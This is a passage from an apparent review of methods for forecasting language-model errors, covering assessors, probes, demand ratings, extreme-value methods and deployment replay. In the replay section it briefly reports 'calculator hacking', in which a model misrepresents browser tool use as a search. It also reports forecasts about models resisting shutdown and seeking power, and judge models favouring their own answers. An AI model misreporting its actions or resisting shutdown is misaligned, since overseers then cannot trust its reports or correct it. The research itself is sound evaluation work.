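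How a team is organised could be another trigger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined agents that estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents that criticised each other's work abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence failed to check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the team produced a confident but unfounded probability. In a third, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint, a failure that did not fit any MAST category cleanly. The paper concludes that predicting the type of failure from a team's configuration appears feasible. The configuration is known in advance, but the paper matched these cases to categories after the failures had occurred, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

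### Teaching people where a model fails

People who can recognise a trigger might learn to avoid the model when the trigger is present. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used a program to find patterns in GPT-3.5's errors on MMLU, then taught the patterns to people. Afterwards, people were no more accurate than before when they answered MMLU questions with the model's help.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested three explanations: there were no patterns worth teaching, the program had described them badly, or accuracy was the wrong measure of success. To decide whether a group of questions is worth teaching, they calculated

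coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers
error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it misses 40 of the 100 questions about percentages, that group has a coverage of 20 percent (40 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 wrong answers to 60 right ones). A vaguer group, "difficult problems", might contain 600 questions and 180 of the errors. Its coverage would be 90 percent, but its error ratio would be 0.43 (180 to 420), and people who avoided the model on those questions would lose 420 right answers.

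Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means one wrong answer in three. They grouped school maths problems by existing labels and found five groups that met this minimum for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6 percent of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, covering 11.2 percent. So there were patterns worth teaching, but most errors on that test fell outside them. Other ways of grouping the problems might have captured more errors.

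The second explanation had more support. The researchers gave several automatic methods the models' errors and scored how well the resulting descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. The method behind the 2023 lessons averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 on seven sets of errors. Showing GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. The scoring also doesn't penalize false patterns, so even a high-scoring method might teach people to avoid questions that the model answers well.

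To test the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the model on each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns from the 2023 study, and asked again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating the model's errors. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. This learning may not make people's answers more accurate when they use the model, because someone may realise that the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer.

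The participants were doctoral students and their friends, and they saw the same questions both times. There was no untaught group for comparison, so practice could account for some of the gain. The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting errors rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

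### From error types to probabilities

Engineers have long had to forecast the errors of people who run nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips from mistakes. In a slip, someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as when a pilot means to move one lever but moves the one beside it. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a pilot misdiagnoses a fault and correctly follows the wrong checklist. Many slips have a predictable direction because a habit takes over from a less familiar action, much as a language model may replace a rare sentence with a common one.

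Unlike Reason's types, human reliability analysis gives probabilities of error. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, describes the method's two principles: every task has some chance of failure even in the best conditions, and worse conditions increase that chance.

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) covers THERP, one of the best-known methods, which came out of the American nuclear industry. Analysts using THERP break a task into steps, look up an error probability for each and adjust it for conditions such as stress. They then combine the steps in a tree of possible outcomes. If a task has three independent steps with error probabilities of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.002, the chance of at least one error is about 0.01. If a colleague catches nine in ten errors at the first step, that step contributes only 0.0003.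 THERP also adjusts for dependence between steps, which would matter when one language model checks another, since models often share errors.

HEART is quicker. It has nine types of task, each with a basic error probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. For each condition present, the analyst judges how fully it applies, from 0 to 1. Then

probability of error = basic probability × product of [(*M* − 1) × *A* + 1]

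where *M* is the maximum multiplier for a condition and *A* is the analyst's judgement. Bell and Holroyd give the example of an operator who has to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure with some checks. The basic probability is 0.003, and three conditions apply.

| Condition | *M* | *A* | Resulting multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The task requires the opposite of a learned technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
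| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The operator's estimated probability of failure is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, or about 0.11, which is roughly one failure in nine attempts. A second analyst who judged each condition to apply half as strongly would get multipliers of 1.4, 3.5 and 2.2 and a probability of about 0.03. Choosing a different task type can change the estimate even more. A "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill" has a basic probability of 0.16. The original multipliers would raise that above 1, so the analyst would have to record failure as certain.

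The multipliers have lasted fairly well. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 met their standards for measuring the effects of such conditions. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, including those for an unfamiliar task (17) and time pressure (11). They revised the other six, raising the one for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added two conditions, distraction and time of day. However, they kept a multiplier if they found nothing to contradict it, so some of the 32 have little new evidence behind them.

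### How accurate the human forecasts are

In the main early test (Kirwan and colleagues, 1997), 30 practitioners estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true error rates the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten HEART and ten a third method. The estimates correlated significantly with the true rates for all three methods, and no method was clearly the best. Bell and Holroyd describe the accuracy as reasonable but warn that two people using HEART can reach very different figures for the same task.

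*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a later study that compared forecasts with the performance of nuclear operators in a simulator. Nine teams of analysts visited the plant, interviewed its training staff and predicted how often crews would fail at certain actions. All four crews failed at the hardest action, three failed at the next hardest, and none failed at the two easier ones.

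Most of the forecasts ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion between the two hardest, but their failure probabilities were less reliable. Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less, and many teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest action. All the teams recognised the easiest action but disagreed widely about how rare failure would be. Too few crews were tested in the simulator to show which of the small probabilities was right.

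Much of the disagreement came from choices the methods left to the analysts, such as how to divide a task or whether operators would have time to correct an error. Studying the situation in more detail did not necessarily produce a better estimate. After decades of development, human reliability analysis is still better at identifying the riskiest tasks than at estimating how often people will fail at them.

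Someone could build a similar method for a language model. Measuring the basic error rates would be far easier, because a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, while a simulator study depends on a few licensed crews. But fixed multipliers might not work. In the grammar experiment by Shaib and colleagues, using another subject's sentence pattern multiplied the largest model's error rate by ten with the original words but slightly lowered it with random ones, so a multiplier measured in one condition would be badly wrong in the other. HEART's multipliers have also stayed in use for decades because people change slowly, whereas developers replace models within months.

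### What a predictive taxonomy has to pass

In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) require human reliability methods to give accurate results in every situation they are meant for and with any competent team of analysts. A taxonomy of model errors should meet the same standard, which involves at least three tests.

Different people should assign the same case to the same type. Language models that do the sorting need this check too. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models acting as judges disagreed about the detailed causes of failures even with identical inputs and definitions. To forecast errors, raters must also agree about questions that the model has not yet answered. This can be difficult, as some people in the teaching study applied patterns to the wrong questions. MAST's kappa of 0.88 does not measure this kind of agreement.

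The types should cover most of the errors that matter without becoming too vague to use. A single type called "wrong answer" would cover every error but wouldn't help predict new ones. Coverage has to be measured again in each new setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep information private. Some of their failures have no counterpart in the MAST taxonomy, and three MAST modes, including loss of the shared conversation history, cannot occur because each agent keeps its own record.

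To test whether a taxonomy helps predict errors, researchers should fix its types and their expected error rates, then sort new questions into those types before running the model on them. Suppose they use the taxonomy to label 200 of 1,000 new questions as risky, and predict errors on 40 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, or 160 in total. If the model gets 32 of the risky questions and 128 of the others wrong, the predicted total is correct, but both groups have an error rate of 16 percent, so the types didn't help predict which questions the model would get wrong. The taxonomy should also predict errors better than simpler methods, such as using the subject of the question or a numerical predictor trained on past results. If it is meant to predict what the wrong answers will be, researchers should also write down those answers before running the model.

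They would then repeat the test on a model released after they had finalized the taxonomy. Tong and colleagues came close to this with DALL-E 3. A fairer test would draw prompts at random from everything MultiMon generated, including prompts that earlier systems handled correctly.

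## How well can failures be forecast before deployment?

Several research groups have made scorable forecasts of model failures. Some predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Others predict how often a kind of failure will occur in real use, or how accurate a model will be on next year's questions. The best forecasts do much better than chance, but most get worse when the new questions differ from the ones used to make the forecast.

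AUROC, the usual score, measures only how well a forecaster ranks questions by risk. Someone deciding which questions to keep away from a model needs a forecaster with a high AUROC. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a forecaster who gives every question a 70 percent chance of success has an AUROC of 0.5, because the forecasts don't distinguish between questions. The forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, since the predicted success rate matches the actual one. To measure calibration error, researchers sort forecasts into bands, such as 60 to 70 percent, and average the gaps between predicted and actual success rates. This error needs to be low when the forecasts are used to estimate the total number of mistakes a model will make.

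### What people expect of a model

Most users rely on their own sense of when to trust a model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that this works badly. In a 2024 challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people did only slightly better than guessing when predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed at a task.

Failures are hard to forecast partly because difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. We can safely assume that a person who can solve a difficult integral can also add, but the same inference about a model may fail. Lexin Zhou and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a model's success on hard questions did not guarantee success on easy ones, even within one subject, so users could not avoid errors by being careful only with questions that people find hard. Vafa and others (2024) found that after seeing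 some of a model's answers, people overestimated how well it would do, especially with larger models and high stakes.

These studies used older models, and today's models make fewer elementary mistakes. That could make the remaining mistakes harder for users to anticipate, since they see fewer examples to learn from.

### Predicting success from the question alone

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates, from the question alone, whether a given model will answer it correctly. Developers run the model on many questions with known answers and train the assessor on the results. The assessor can then screen new questions before they reach the model.

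Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate why predictability matters with two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but they occur at random. The first is safer because a person can take over after dark.

One study tested 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor, which is a classifier trained to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The pairs combined 41 models with four ways of turning text into numbers and three standard classifiers. The assessors learned from part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 exam-style questions, and made predictions about the rest. Most were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

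Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a user could give a model without exceeding a chosen error rate. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an assessor ranks all 1,000 by risk. If the 500 that look safest contain 50 errors, a user who tolerates a 10 percent error rate can give the model half the questions. If the safest 200 contain 10 errors, a user who tolerates only 5 percent can give it a fifth. In the actual tests, the best pairs of model and assessor did well at a tolerance of 20 percent, but the share of usable questions fell sharply at 10 percent. At tolerances below 5 percent, it was close to zero for every pair.

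The assessors did even worse on 5,761 reasoning problems from a different collection. Different pairs also did best there, so choosing an assessor by its results on familiar questions did not yield the best one for unfamiliar questions.

### Reading a model's state before it answers

A model's internal activity may contain information about its chances that the wording of a question does not. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded this activity in six open models, just after each had read a question and before it produced any of its answer. They ran each model on trivia questions and averaged the activity separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. If *m*₁ is the average for right answers, *m*₀ the average for wrong ones and *h* the activity on a new question, then

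score = (*h* − midpoint of *m*₀ and *m*₁) · *w* / ‖*w*‖, where *w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

The score measures how far the new question lies towards the "right answer" side. Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *m*₁ is (3, 1) and *m*₀ is (1, 1), the midpoint is (2, 1) and only the first number matters. A question with activity (2.5, 4) scores +0.5, which puts it on the "right answer" side.

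The researchers compared this probe with an assessor that used only the question's text, and with the confidence the model reported when asked. The probe and the assessor learned only from trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Text-based assessor | Stated confidence | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
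| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Single sums | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The assessor beat the probe on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the probe was nearly always better on other factual topics. This suggests that the assessor had learned patterns specific to trivia. Stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's confidence on sums scored 0.91 and beat the probe for that model.

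No method did well on the word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently. But a probe trained on trivia predicted success on single sums quite well, so the number of steps may matter more than the subject. Before a model answers, its internal state can reflect whether it has learned a fact, but an error in the third step of a calculation has not happened yet. This explanation would fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer.

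The probe gave its lowest scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know", so it seems to track something like confidence. It can therefore give a high score to a question that a model answers confidently but wrongly. One of the highest-scoring errors of a small Mistral model was to say that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, perhaps because the name is familiar.

The method needs little data: 160 trivia questions were enough for a useful probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

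### Rating what a question demands

Lexin Zhou also led a project that describes questions by what they require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proceed in four steps:

1. **Rate the questions.** A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved in their absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
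2. **Test the model.** The researchers ran 15 models on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. **Draw up a profile.** For each scale, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. At each level, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a question that is hard for another reason does not distort the curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
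4. **Predict success on new questions.** Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

Comparing profiles in this way gives an explanation as well as a forecast. But Zhou and colleagues scored forecasts from a more powerful method, a random forest trained for each model on its past results. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's text, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. Each cell below shows the AUROC followed by the calibration error. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

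| Questions | Demand ratings | Text summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but ranked questions no better. They were most useful on new benchmarks, where the text summary did worse than chance. The summary's AUROC for the largest Llama model was 0.39, so it tended to assign a lower risk of failure to questions that model got wrong than to questions it got right.

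The ratings lost accuracy too, mainly for models that write out their reasoning. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 63 tasks cover. Both problems will have grown, because current models are much stronger than o1.

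Even the text summary reached an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks, well above the best text-based assessors in PredictaBoard, which reached about 0.7. The mixture of questions probably explains the gap. The 63 tasks range from calculating dates to olympiad mathematics, so an assessor can do well just by recognising which task a question belongs to. A clinic that asks many similar questions should expect a lower AUROC than these averages.

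A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. *ADeLe*, a post by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. By comparison, always predicting success would have been about 70 percent accurate in the 2025 tests, where GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly and the Llama model 68 percent.

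### Predicting what the answer will say

Assessors, probes and demand ratings predict whether an error will occur, but not what the wrong answer will be. The simplest way to forecast what a model will say is to count what it said before. Żatuchin (2026) did this in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each of 54 requests for software recommendations three times per round of testing. The forecast probability that an answer would name a brand was the share of earlier answers to the same request that had named it, limited to between 5 and 95 percent.

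Żatuchin used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of whether an answer would mention a brand. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the brand is mentioned and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasts based on six earlier answers scored 0.026 after 8 hours and 0.033 after 52 days, while forecasts based on each brand's overall popularity scored about 0.10. Each round included three answers to each request, and no brand went from appearing in all three to appearing in none in the next round, or the reverse.

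The study covers one company's models, and Żatuchin works for a firm that tracks such recommendations. Naming a brand is also not an error, though a wrong answer that a model gives on every attempt should be just as easy to forecast this way. The main drawback is that the method works only for questions someone has already asked the model, and by then they could check the answers. The method would help most where thousands of users ask the same few questions.

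### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A test with 1,000 prompts will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000, but a popular service would produce it many times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They estimate the probability that a prompt will cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a dangerous one.

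They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

then for large *n*

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*.

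If *p*, the riskiest prompt's chance of causing the failure, is written as 10 to the power −*d*, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *d* by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the failure (*d* = 4) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance (*d* = 3), the factor is 0.75.

| Number of prompts | *d* | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
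|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The last two rows are forecasts, so someone who saw no failures in 1,000 attempts could still predict that at least one prompt in 100,000 would fail about 2% of the time.

The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 percent.

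Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

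The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. Jones and colleagues did not test false answers, but the same calculation would apply to a specific one, such as a made-up figure for the lethal dose of a common drug. The forecaster would need a reliable way to recognise the failure, and either access to the model's probabilities or enough samples to estimate them.

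In the largest test, the forecast covered about a thousand times as many prompts as it was based on. Forecasts for services that handle billions of prompts would have to extrapolate further. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, but attackers have strong reason to use different ones.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI gets realistic prompts by reusing its customers' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 replies in 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the researchers grade real traffic the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

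OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a test of forecasts made by simulating deployment. The test covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories, such as sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The summary reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15.

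Replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 of them. Such prompts are useful for testing how a model handles hard cases but are not representative of what users ask.

Replay did less well when compared with a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A developer who relied on replay only when it predicted a large change would need to know how often those predictions are false alarms.

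The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors, especially where the model used tools. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

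To simulate sessions for coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool responses. A model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. Models being tested also rarely noticed that they were in a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all of the older, artificial tests.

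Two details limit what the scores show. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release. The same grader also judged both the replays and the real traffic. Any misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both, so a forecast could closely match the measured rate even if that rate differs from the true one.

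Replay can, in principle, measure any behaviour that a grader can recognise, but it cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The extrapolation by Jones and colleagues might help with those. A hospital that has kept its staff's questions to one model, for example, could put them to a possible replacement and have doctors check a sample of the answers for errors. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. When OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from a collection called WildChat, the average forecast error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data.

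### Scores that go out of date

Even if the model stays the same, the questions it receives change over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court documents and medical abstracts. They wanted to know which past scores best predict a model's accuracy on the next period's items.

Benchmarks usually pool items from many years into one average. Suppose a model scores 80, 76, 72 and 68 percent on items from four successive years, and then 64 percent on the fifth. Using the pooled average of the first four years, 74 percent, to forecast the fifth gives an error of 10 points, compared with 4 points using the fourth year's score. Across the real datasets, using the latest score instead of the pooled average cut the forecast error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth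 for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, it cut the error by 45 percent. Standard forecasting methods that use the whole sequence of scores reduced the error further on the monthly data.

As the material got newer, two versions of GPT-5.6 got better at answering questions about news articles but worse at predicting which papers a scientific article would cite. On both tasks, forecasts of the models' accuracy were less reliable when they were based on older scores.

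Part of the explanation may be that writing changes over time. Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from single years and found that each model best predicted text from nearby years. Models trained on older text did worse on newer text than models trained on newer text did on older text. Deployment involves the harder case, because models are used on text written after their training data was collected.

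These forecasts predict average accuracy, so they can show that a model is becoming less reliable but not which questions it will get wrong. They also require dated test items, and someone has to keep adding new ones.

### What each forecast requires

| Method | What it predicts | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based assessor | Success on one question | The model's graded answers to many similar questions |
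| Internal probe | Success on one question | A few hundred graded answers and access to the model's internals |
| Demand ratings | Success on one question, with a possible reason | Graded answers to a wide range of rated questions, and ratings for each new question |
| Counts of earlier answers | What an answer will contain | Several earlier answers to the same question |
| Extreme-value method | The risk of a rare failure | Failure probabilities for hundreds of representative prompts |
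| Replay | How often a behaviour will occur in use | Recent real conversations, realistic tools and a reliable grader |
| Latest score or trend | Average accuracy in the next period | Regular scores on dated questions |

Every method on the list requires running the model or an earlier version of it. A buyer with only a description of the model and its intended use could not apply any of them and would have to rely on published error patterns, which may not hold for that model.

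### Whether knowing the cause helps

Most of these methods don't rely on an explanation of why models fail. On familiar questions, this doesn't seem to make their forecasts much worse. Text-based assessors slightly outperformed probes on trivia, and a fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. Żatuchin's simple counts also outperformed a statistical model that used features of the request and the brand, although that model had fewer earlier answers to learn from.

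The ranking of the forecasting methods changed when the questions changed. Demand ratings and internal probes both remained more accurate than methods that relied on wording, probably because they more directly reflect what makes a question hard for the model. Similarly, in the competition to predict people's choices between gambles, a random forest predicted poorly without psychological measures and well with them.

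Neither the ratings nor the probes fully identify why a model fails. The forecasts that Zhou and colleagues scored are based on correlations between ratings and past failures, although the paper describes its explanations as causal. The ratings would not show, for example, that a model gives the answer that fits the typical case.

Understanding the cause of a failure can also show when to distrust a forecast. Calculator hacking, for example, depends on a browser tool, so anyone who knew this would have had reason to doubt a replay that imitated the tool badly.

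A direct test would give a good assessor information about one suspected cause of error and check whether its forecasts improve on new kinds of question. This is harder for category-level shortcuts, because the forecaster does not know the right answers. In the earlier example of birds' eggs, a user who has to ask about the colour cannot tell which species are the exceptions. The assessor could instead receive a measure of how much egg colour varies within the family. If the model uses the shortcut, errors should be more common in families where colour varies a lot, and the forecaster could know how much it varies before asking about any species.

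## Do known error patterns survive the next model?

The forecasts from dated test questions held the model fixed while the material changed, but in practice the model changes too. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, cites figures from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that AI models in use have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. An error taxonomy is useful for forecasting only if the errors it lists persist in later models.

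### Fifty findings tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. One came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of its citations were fabricated. Fabricated citations were rare when Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

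To compare findings measured in different units, they expressed each one as a relative effect size *e*, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. On a simple ratio, a model that invented 11 percent of its citations, compared with 55 percent in the original paper, would score 0.2. They then fitted a trend line to the models' scores by release date and classed a finding as expired if the line was at 0.2 or below at the end of September 2026.

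If the line is straight and falls from 0.9 for models released in July 2024 to 0.1 for models released in September 2026, it crosses 0.2 around June 2026. A finding published in March 2025 would then have lasted about 15 months.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of long texts, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
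| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, two-hop questions, hallucination in niche fields, invented names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

A model shows the reversal curse when it has learned "A is B" but fails to work out that B is A. Two-hop questions, such as where a film's director was born, require combining two facts. A separate study supports the finding that judge models still favour their own answers. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

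A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives some figures for how long findings about language models hold. About 60 percent were still visible in new models two years after publication. Those that expired lasted about 16 months on average, and the shortest-lived, that models reason for too long about simple sums, lasted about six weeks. The 16-month average leaves out every finding that has not expired, so it understates how long a finding picked at random should last.

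### What the expiry rate does and doesn't measure

Queen and Zou chose highly cited findings, which are unlikely to be typical. Striking results tend to attract more citations, and some are striking partly by luck. If the original paper overstated an effect, *e* will come out below 1 even if models have not changed. Developers also hear about famous failures and can train against them. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the 44 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

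Reusing the original prompts keeps the comparison fair, but the newer model may have been trained on them. The same concern applies to the trick puzzles whose tempting wrong answers disappeared between GPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. A model that correctly counts the letters in "strawberry" may still miscount the letters in other words.

The trend lines average over differences between models. If nine of ten new models had an *e* of 0.05 and the tenth had an *e* of 1, their average would be about 0.15. The finding would count as expired, although a company using the tenth model would still see the error at full strength. Queen and Zou make the same point about their own verdicts, and some of the models in their study still fabricate citations. For a buyer, "expired" means that the error is no longer a safe default assumption, and that a quick test of the specific model is more useful than the literature.

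A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, examined this with a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status between pieces. Models had to estimate which of the opponent's pieces held it. In earlier work, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had done worse than an even spread of probability over the pieces. On new games with the original set-up, it again did worse, by 0.053 on a measure of squared error. When Joshi ran the same model on a single day with both the original set-up and a rebuilt one, its error was 0.043 lower with the rebuilt one, nearly as much as the deficit. Six parts of the set-up had changed at once, so the cause is unknown. The next Gemini model he tested did slightly better than the even spread.

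Queen and Zou used the same set-up for all 20 models, which makes comparisons among them more reliable. The comparison with the original paper is more likely to be affected by differences in set-up, and *e* depends on that comparison.

Despite these limits, old results are poor predictors of simple failures. Publication delays make the problem worse. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain biology questions. All of the paper's AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

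### A bias that outlasted the models

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) followed one bias through several models in more detail. Language models from five companies read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

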